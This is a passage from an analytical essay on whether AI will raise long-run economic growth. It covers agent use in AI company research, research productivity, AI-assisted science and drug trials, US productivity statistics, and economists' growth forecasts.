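Agents save less time when their work is unreliable. Suppose a project takes a researcher ten hours, two of them spent choosing the question and judging the answer. If agents do the other eight hours perfectly, the researcher can complete five times as many projects. If the researcher then needs another four hours to check for errors and inflated claims, they can complete only about 1.7 times as many. More computers would not raise that figure unless they reduced the time spent on checking.

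### AI research inside the companies

AI companies use agents in their own research every day, so they are the best place to check whether AI can add to the supply of researchers. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than measures such as the number of experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

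Agents' success at OpenAI varies greatly from task to task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), citing a later OpenAI post, reports that they complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs but fail at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. Some researchers' agents use up to $23,000 worth of computing a day. This spending shows that companies think agents are useful and that each of these researchers is directing a great deal of automated work.

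The writer Ramez Naam sees the companies' data as a reason to distrust forecasts based on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares two estimates of the length of task that agents complete 80 percent of the time. For the best models on 1 September, an extrapolation from METR's data gives 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's own central estimate is about 12 minutes, a 133-fold difference. The two figures do not measure quite the same ability, because OpenAI's figure is for everyday tasks, which may have vague instructions or no solution. Still, success on everyday tasks is more relevant to how much research a company can hand over to agents.

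Evidence from Anthropic points the other way. According to a summary of a METR investigation in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company has progressed roughly twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration, and it saw no strong diminishing returns.

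Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to prevent competitors from learning confidential methods. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

A new technique can speed up progress even if people do all the research. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability have accelerated since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. These models have improved two to three times as fast as others. In the stagnation scenario, a new field similarly makes up for the exhaustion of older ones. But reasoning models probably do not explain the whole acceleration at Anthropic, because they first appeared during the earlier period METR used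 for comparison.

### Research productivity in AI

AI is improving much faster than any technology that Bloom and colleagues studied. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Cheaper chips can contribute to that fall, so it overstates what AI researchers achieved. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower measure and estimates that the computing a model needs for the same performance falls about sixfold a year.

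Research effort has also grown quickly, but outsiders don't know exactly how quickly. AI companies publish little about how many researchers they employ. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the computing behind the company's models have typically been too high.

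The table shows what several growth rates of research effort would imply if efficiency improved sixfold every year. It uses the semi-endogenous equation and assumes that doubling effort doubles the pace of progress.

| Growth of research effort each year | Change in research productivity each year | Difficulty of further growth after efficiency doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | −50 percent | 1.3 times |
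| 3-fold | −67 percent | 1.5 times |
| 4.5-fold | −78 percent | 1.8 times |
| 10-fold | −90 percent | 2.4 times |

In every row, research productivity falls far faster than the steepest decline that Bloom and colleagues measured, which was about 11 percent a year, so ideas are getting harder to find in AI too. But AI also makes far more progress each year. In the US economy as a whole, each doubling of technology makes further growth about eight times as hard, and by this measure AI is much closer to computer chips than to the economy.

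The last column matters if AI takes over AI research. Doubling a model's efficiency would let the same chips run about twice as many automated researchers. Progress would then speed up if further growth had become less than twice as hard, as in the first three rows, and slow down otherwise. Speeding up would be harder if research also depends on large experiments, because twice as many researchers would have to share the same computing power. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI warn that the debate about self-accelerating research rests on shaky data and assumptions, and recommend experiments to improve the evidence.

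### Scientists who use AI

Rapid progress in AI would have a much larger effect on growth if it also sped up research in other fields. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. However, AI use was associated with a range of topics about 5 percent narrower and 22 percent less engagement between scientists.

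The difference in output is not all due to AI, since productive scientists may adopt new tools sooner. The narrower range of topics is a problem in the stagnation scenario, where new fields have to replace exhausted ones. AI works best where data are plentiful, usually in established fields. If it mainly draws scientists to those fields, it could use up the ideas left there sooner without opening new fields.

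Much of that evidence predates language models, which may have a different effect. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers papers posted to three large online archives. After scientists began using language models, they posted between a third and 60 percent more papers, depending on the archive, and cited a wider variety of earlier work. But polished writing became a less reliable sign of good research, so some of the extra papers probably reflect easier writing rather than more discoveries.

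### Drugs designed with AI

Medicine shows more clearly what happens when AI speeds up only part of the research. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered drugs passed phase I trials, which mainly test safety. The historical pass rate is much lower. In phase II, which tests whether a drug seems to work, about 40 percent passed, close to the historical average, though only ten drugs had reached that phase.

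Jayatunga and colleagues estimate that a drug's overall chance of success would rise from 5–10 percent to 9–18 percent if the higher phase I success rate held up and later trials went as usual. That would nearly double the number of successful drugs from a given number of candidates. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity for new drugs fell 3.5 percent a year, so a doubling would make up for about 20 years of decline. In the stagnation scenario, AI has a similar effect across the economy.

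AI does little to shorten drug trials. Suppose a drug takes four years to design and eight years to test. If AI cuts the design time to a day, the drug still needs eight years of testing. Companies could design many more drugs at once, but each would need its own trials and patients, so costs would rise with the number of drugs.

One of the most advanced examples is rentosertib, a treatment for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. AI helped identify the protein it targets and design the molecule. In a trial that Xu, Ren and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The volume of air patients could breathe out rose by about 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by about 20 millilitres on the placebo. The result is promising, but the trial was small, and only longer trials can show whether the benefit lasts.

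### Findings that would count against the scenario

The stagnation scenario requires research efficiency to double about once a generation. If AI made all scientists twice as productive by 2050, that would roughly match the scenario. Even a doubling within five years would fit, provided that AI's contribution stopped there.

Repeated fast doublings of research efficiency would be much harder to reconcile with unchanged long-run growth. If efficiency doubled every ten years across all fields while research effort grew 1 percent a year, TFP growth would approach 2.6 percent a year, twice its postwar rate. With a doubling every five years, it would approach 5 percent. Only AI research shows signs of efficiency gains this fast, and it is a small part of all research.

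Better results on open-ended tests would also count against the scenario, especially in fields that depend on physical experiments. One such result would be agents regularly answering unpublished questions in chemistry or medicine to the satisfaction of the scientists who posed them, with twice as many agents producing twice as many good answers without more human supervision. AI would then add to the supply of researchers, and the history of electricity would be a poor guide to its effects.

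The scenario could also fail because AI helps research too little. If scientists publish far more papers but drugs, materials and crops improve no faster for the same research effort, AI will not offset the slowdown in older fields, and growth will fall below 2 percent.

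## Productivity statistics and forecasts for the AI years

US productivity is growing faster than in the 2010s, but at about its average pace since the Second World War. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It has grown by an average of 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2 percent since 1947. So far, growth has stayed close to its long-run average, as one would expect in the stagnation scenario.

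TFP growth has picked up too. The table gives annual figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics for private businesses outside farming.

| Period | Labour productivity growth (percent a year) | TFP growth (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 2024 only | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 2025 only | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Labour productivity grew nearly 3.0 percent a year during the computing boom of 1995–2004, which spans the first two rows. In his August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Chad Syverson dates the current acceleration to mid-2022, after the distortions of the pandemic had passed, and finds that productivity has grown about 2.2 percent a year since then. If that continued for a decade, GDP per person would end up 7 percent higher than if productivity grew 1.5 percent a year. Syverson calls such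 a gain substantial but "hardly unprecedented".

The most recent figures for total factor productivity (TFP) are weaker. In the San Francisco Fed's quarterly series, TFP grew 1.1 percent in the four quarters to mid-2026, but businesses were using their workers and machines more intensively. Adjusted for that, TFP fell 0.4 percent.

The gains are also uneven. Productivity at nonfinancial corporations rose 5.0 percent in the year to the third quarter, while in manufacturing it fell slightly. The Kansas City Fed found that industries producing about 64 percent of the economy's value added contributed nothing, on net, to productivity growth during the generative AI years.

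### Whether AI explains the pickup

Syverson thinks AI is unlikely to have started the acceleration, given the timing. In mid-2022 ChatGPT did not yet exist, and investment in AI was small relative to the economy. Americans were also changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates as the pandemic ended, which could have raised productivity without AI. AI may have contributed later, since by 2025 spending on AI infrastructure was large enough to stand out in national investment statistics.

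If AI were behind the pickup, industries that use more of it should have accelerated more. Syverson compared each sector's contribution to productivity growth in 2007–2019 and 2019–2025. Sectors with more AI use did improve more, but the relationship was weak enough to be a coincidence, mainly because retail accelerated sharply while using little AI. Without retail the correlation more than doubles, though Syverson admits that leaving out an inconvenient sector puts him on "thin statistical ice". The Kansas City Fed also found faster growth in industries with more AI use, but this explained only a small part of the overall pickup.

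Most companies still do not use AI. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites Census Bureau surveys from late 2025 in which 18 percent of US firms used it. These firms employed 32 percent of workers, since large companies adopt sooner. By December 2026 about a quarter of firms used AI, and more than 60 percent did in computing and publishing, according to Census figures in *Fortune*'s *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Many people with access to AI use it only occasionally. In a Gallup survey from the third quarter of 2026, 53 percent of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily.

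A rough calculation shows that AI use could have added only a little to output so far. Korinek and colleagues estimate from records of Anthropic's Claude use that AI is relevant to about 14 percent of work, and assume that people use it for a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of all work. (Their paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company, and Charles Jones is a co-author.) If AI makes that work 35 percent more productive, and workers earn 60 percent of national income, output rises by about 0.3 percent (0.014 × 0.35 × 0.6). Growth of 2.2 percent a year instead of 1.5 for four years raises output by about 2.8 percent, nine times as much. Korinek and colleagues consider their 14 percent conservative, but even three times as much AI use would leave most of the pickup in growth unexplained. The calculation excludes data centre construction, which raises output whether or not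 anyone uses AI productively.

Company profits show a similar delay between use and results. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. Profits are an imperfect guide to productivity, because competition can force companies to pass gains on to customers as lower prices. But if AI had already cut most companies' costs substantially, more of them would probably have reported an effect.

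### Software's contribution to growth

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, reach a far larger number. They attribute half of US labour productivity growth between 2017 and 2024 to software and software research, and they treat this as a reflection of AI. Productivity grew 2.0 percent a year in that period, and they add up two contributions:

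1. *Making software.* The software industries produce about 6 percent of business output, and their TFP grew about 5.6 percent a year. Multiplying the two gives nearly 0.4 percentage points.
2. *Using software.* Software earned about 7 percent of business income, and the amount of software per hour worked grew almost 10 percent a year. This gives almost 0.7 points.

They define software broadly, to include the programs that businesses buy or write, research on new software products, and research on software inside other products, such as a robot's control system. They include so much because training an AI model is largely software research, and official statistics have no separate category for AI. By their estimate, software accounted for 45 percent of all US business research spending in 2022.

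The result is good evidence that software matters for growth, but much weaker evidence about AI. A payroll program counts as much as a language model if it costs the same, and the industry data include newspaper publishers. Software already accounted for half of productivity growth in 2012–2017, when it contributed 0.4 of 0.8 percentage points. Its contribution later rose to 1.0 points.

That increase coincided with advances in AI. Researchers at Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, but ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so most of the period came before businesses used such models widely. Cloud computing and the shift to online work during the pandemic could also have increased spending on software. Bontadini and colleagues acknowledge that further research is needed to establish whether AI caused the acceleration.

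Steam engine production took about 100 years to reach 4 percent of British GDP, while software production is already that large in some economies. If AI improves software production, it could therefore raise growth much sooner than steam did. This comparison has no bearing on whether AI's effects on growth would last.

### What a few years of data can show

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) estimates the chance that the economy has entered a lasting period of fast productivity growth, using a statistical model that treats the past 70 years as a series of fast and slow periods. With data to the end of 2025, the estimate is 57 percent based on labour productivity but only 21 percent based on total factor productivity (TFP).

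Labour productivity growth and TFP growth differ partly because of the investment boom, since extra equipment and software raise labour productivity but not TFP. In 2025, additional capital per hour worked accounted for 0.9 of the 2.2 percentage points of labour productivity growth. A surge in data centre construction can raise growth in this way for several years, but the extra growth ends when the stock of data centres stops expanding so quickly.

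The same disagreement appeared in the 1990s. When the San Francisco Fed's economists reran their model with data only up to 1997, labour productivity was again the more optimistic measure, and neither showed for certain that a boom had begun. They see this as a reason for cautious optimism today. But the 1990s boom was temporary, so a close repeat would fit the stagnation scenario very well.

Productivity is also hard to measure promptly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, then raised the figure to 4.9 percent. Quartz (2026) reported that the bureau had cut its first-quarter estimate from 0.8 to 0.3 percent. These revisions are larger than many forecasts of what AI will add to productivity growth. Quarterly fluctuations largely cancel out over a year, but later revisions can change annual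 figures too.

The starting year can matter just as much. The St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* shows TFP rising 3.9 percent in 2021, falling 1.1 percent in 2022 and rising 1.6 percent in 2023. Growth averaged 1.3 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, more than twice the 2007–2019 rate. Including 2022 lowers the average to 0.7 percent, barely above the 2007–2019 rate.

Suppose that TFP growth in a typical year differs from its trend by 1.5 percentage points, a little less than in 2021–2025, and that the deviations in different years are unrelated. A three-year average then has a margin of error of about plus or minus 1.7 points. Explosive growth of 10 percent a year would therefore be obvious almost at once, but detecting a rise of half a point would take about 35 years.

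Even a perfectly measured boom could be a level effect, with growth returning to its earlier rate once nearly all companies have adopted AI. The productivity J-curve can also distort the figures in the meantime. Fast growth until 2035 would therefore show that AI is an important technology, but economists could tell whether it had changed the long-run growth rate only after adoption had slowed.

### Forecasts of AI's contribution

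Most early forecasts used task accounting, which estimates how much work AI can do and how much money it saves on that work. Bontadini and colleagues illustrate the method with rounded numbers from a 2024 study for the OECD. If AI can help with 30 percent of tasks, companies find it profitable for 20 percent of those, and it cuts the cost of the tasks where they use it by 30 percent, total costs fall by 1.8 percent. Spread over ten years, that adds 0.18 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

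Small changes to these inputs produce very different forecasts. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over a decade, because he thought most of the tasks within its reach were of low value or too hard to automate reliably. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same method in 2024 with more optimistic inputs, and their central estimate was about 0.7 percentage points a year. Both forecasts are now mainly of historical interest because they drew on what models could do in 2023 and early 2024, before AI agents could complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

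The method also tends to forecast a higher level of GDP but not lastingly faster growth, because it starts from a fixed list of tasks and the added growth ends when companies have automated them. For example, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected in 2025 that AI would raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075, with almost no effect on long-run growth.

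Bontadini and colleagues expect a larger and more durable contribution from AI, as much as 1 percentage point a year in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. They assume that AI will speed up progress in the industries that produce software, designs and other knowledge, which leads other industries to invest more in those products. Growth stays higher as long as the knowledge industries keep improving faster than the rest. If ideas get harder to find in those industries too, their lead will eventually shrink. The calculation leaves out the possibility that AI transforms science.

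Korinek and colleagues modeled three scenarios for 2030 without assigning them probabilities. In their model, AI can do some office and professional work, but not physical work. In the modest scenario, people use AI for 4 percent of the tasks that workers do, and GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI. In the substantial scenario, they use AI for 12 percent of tasks, and GDP is 8.3 percent higher. In the extreme scenario, AI is involved in 30 percent of tasks, GDP is 32 percent higher, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Korinek and colleagues also put the expectations of 10,980 US adults into the model, and the median answers produced a result close to the substantial scenario.

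Faster research contributes very little, even in the extreme scenario. The stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI, because laboratories still depend on physical work and better ideas take time to accumulate. Korinek and colleagues think this figure is probably too low, since the model omits robots and some of the feedback between research and automation. Their projections also end in 2030, so even the fastest growth rates describe a transition rather than long-run growth.

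Official and private forecasters mostly expect little change. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), these forecasters typically expect US GDP to grow 2.0 percent a year over the medium run and 1.7 percent over the long run. Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI experts and others the same question, and the median answer in every group was 2.5 percent. The Conference Board, a business research group, forecasts 1.9 percent. The table compares these numbers with the estimates of AI's contribution.

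| Forecast | Method | Horizon | Added growth (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | Task accounting | Ten years | Under 0.1 (TFP) |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | Task accounting | Ten years | 0.7 (TFP) |
| Penn Wharton (2025) | Economic model | Long run | Under 0.04 (productivity) |
| Bontadini and colleagues | Growth accounting | Long run | Up to 1.0 (labour productivity) |
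| Korinek and colleagues, modest | Simulation | 2030 | 0.4 (GDP) |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | Simulation | 2030 | 3.4 (GDP) |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | Simulation | 2030 | 13.4 (GDP) |
| Karger and colleagues | Survey | 2030 | Not separate; total GDP growth of 2.5 percent |
| Conference Board | Projection | 2025–2039 | Not separate; total GDP growth of 1.9 percent |

The rows use different measures of growth. An extra percentage point of TFP growth eventually adds more than a percentage point to labour productivity growth, because it also encourages investment. GDP growth also depends on changes in how many people work.

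### Growth without AI

A forecast that AI will add half a percentage point to growth contradicts the stagnation scenario only if growth from other sources holds steady. If growth without AI falls by half a point, total growth does not change. The scenario depends on AI making about this kind of contribution. Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 0.7 points would keep growth at 2 percent if it would otherwise have dropped to 1.3 percent, whereas Acemoglu's estimate would leave it well below 2 percent.

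Korinek and colleagues compare their scenarios with an economy in which GDP grows 2.0 percent a year without AI. In their modest scenario, AI raises growth to 2.4 percent in 2030. But older sources of growth are running out. If that lowered growth without AI to 1.6 percent, the same contribution from AI would bring it back to 2.0 percent, and nothing unusual would appear in the statistics. No plausible decline in other sources could offset the 13 points of extra growth in the extreme scenario.

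Axios' *The U.S. economy is slowing, but AI might stem the tide* reports that the Conference Board expects GDP growth to average 1.9 percent a year between 2025 and 2039, down from 2.4 percent since 2000. In this forecast, an ageing population, less immigration and pressure on government budgets reduce growth, while investment and productivity gains from AI offset part of the loss. If AI contributed half a point, for example, growth without it would be 1.4 percent.

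These forecasts are for total output, but the 2 percent trend is in income per person. The US population grew about 0.8 percent a year between 2000 and 2025, so total growth of 2.4 percent was about 1.6 percent per person. If population growth slowed to 0.3 percent a year, which is plausible with fewer births and less immigration, the forecast of 1.9 percent would also mean 1.6 percent per person. The slowdown that the Conference Board predicts would then come entirely from slower population growth, and growth per person would continue at its recent pace, below the long-run 2 percent.

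Ageing makes the comparison even harder. As the share of people who are retired rises, output per person grows more slowly than output per worker. AI could then raise productivity growth noticeably while income per person grew no faster than before, even if ideas had not become harder to find.

### What economists and AI experts expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the public. They asked about growth in general and in three scenarios, in which AI made slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can do nearly any job in a home or factory.

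Economists gave this rapid scenario a 14 percent chance on average. Their median forecast for GDP growth in 2050 under it was 3.5 percent, only one percentage point above their overall forecast. The forecasts differed mainly because respondents disagreed about the economic effects of very capable AI, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey with several universities and the Chicago Fed, lists the economists' reasons in a summary with the same title. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Work that still requires people would hold back the rest of the economy, and shortages of energy and chips might too. Trade wars, ageing and lower immigration could cancel out part of the gain. Some economists also doubted that a rich country could sustain growth above 10 percent, because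 none ever has.

These are good reasons to expect a delay, but some fit the rapid scenario poorly. If robots can do nearly all physical work, far fewer tasks depend on people, and growth explodes under that condition in Jones and Tonetti's simulations. Growth would be 3.5 percent in such a world only if other strong limits held it back, such as regulation, energy or people's reluctance to use machines. Economists were also very unsure, with an 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent for growth in 2050 given rapid progress.

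The overall median forecast of 2.5 percent is also less conservative than it seems. If the population grows by 0.3 percent a year, growth per person would be 2.2 percent, compared with about 1.6 percent since 2000. Most respondents therefore seem to expect AI to return growth to its long-run trend or slightly above it, which is close to the stagnation scenario.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a similar outlook in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still expect AI to be important. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building useful products with them and getting people to adopt those products. Fast progress in methods does not ensure fast progress in products or adoption, because organisations change slowly and mistakes in fields such as medicine can do serious harm.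 They expect the economic effects to unfold over decades, with many people's jobs shifting towards directing and checking AI.

The share of US firms using AI rose only from 18 percent to about 25 percent in roughly a year, which supports the argument that AI will spread slowly. But that argument is mostly about speed and human control, and it includes no prediction that growth will stay at 2 percent. A slow transition could still end with faster growth. The argument is also weaker if AI can help companies reorganise, or if new companies built around AI replace those that adopt it slowly.

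People who reject the scenario, such as Peter McCluskey, usually expect AI to replace human labour instead of spreading as a tool. Erdil and Besiroglu give explosive growth even odds, and Jones himself leans towards acceleration. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 tended to expect AI to cause major scientific breakthroughs.

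Most recent forecasts of AI progress have been too low. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd himself predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of the year, but they reached 94 percent by September.

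Such errors need not carry over to economic growth. Revenue of $100 billion is only about 0.3 percent of US GDP, and some of it comes from other countries. A model can go from failing a mathematics test to nearly perfect marks without changing how a hospital or a building site works. The scores are still a reason to put more weight on rapid progress than economists did in early 2026. But by the economists' own answers, if their medians are treated as averages, raising the chance of rapid progress from 14 to 50 percent would lift expected growth only from 2.5 to about 2.9 percent. Expected growth would be much higher only if they had misjudged how very capable AI affects an economy, and forecasters have no track record on that question yet.
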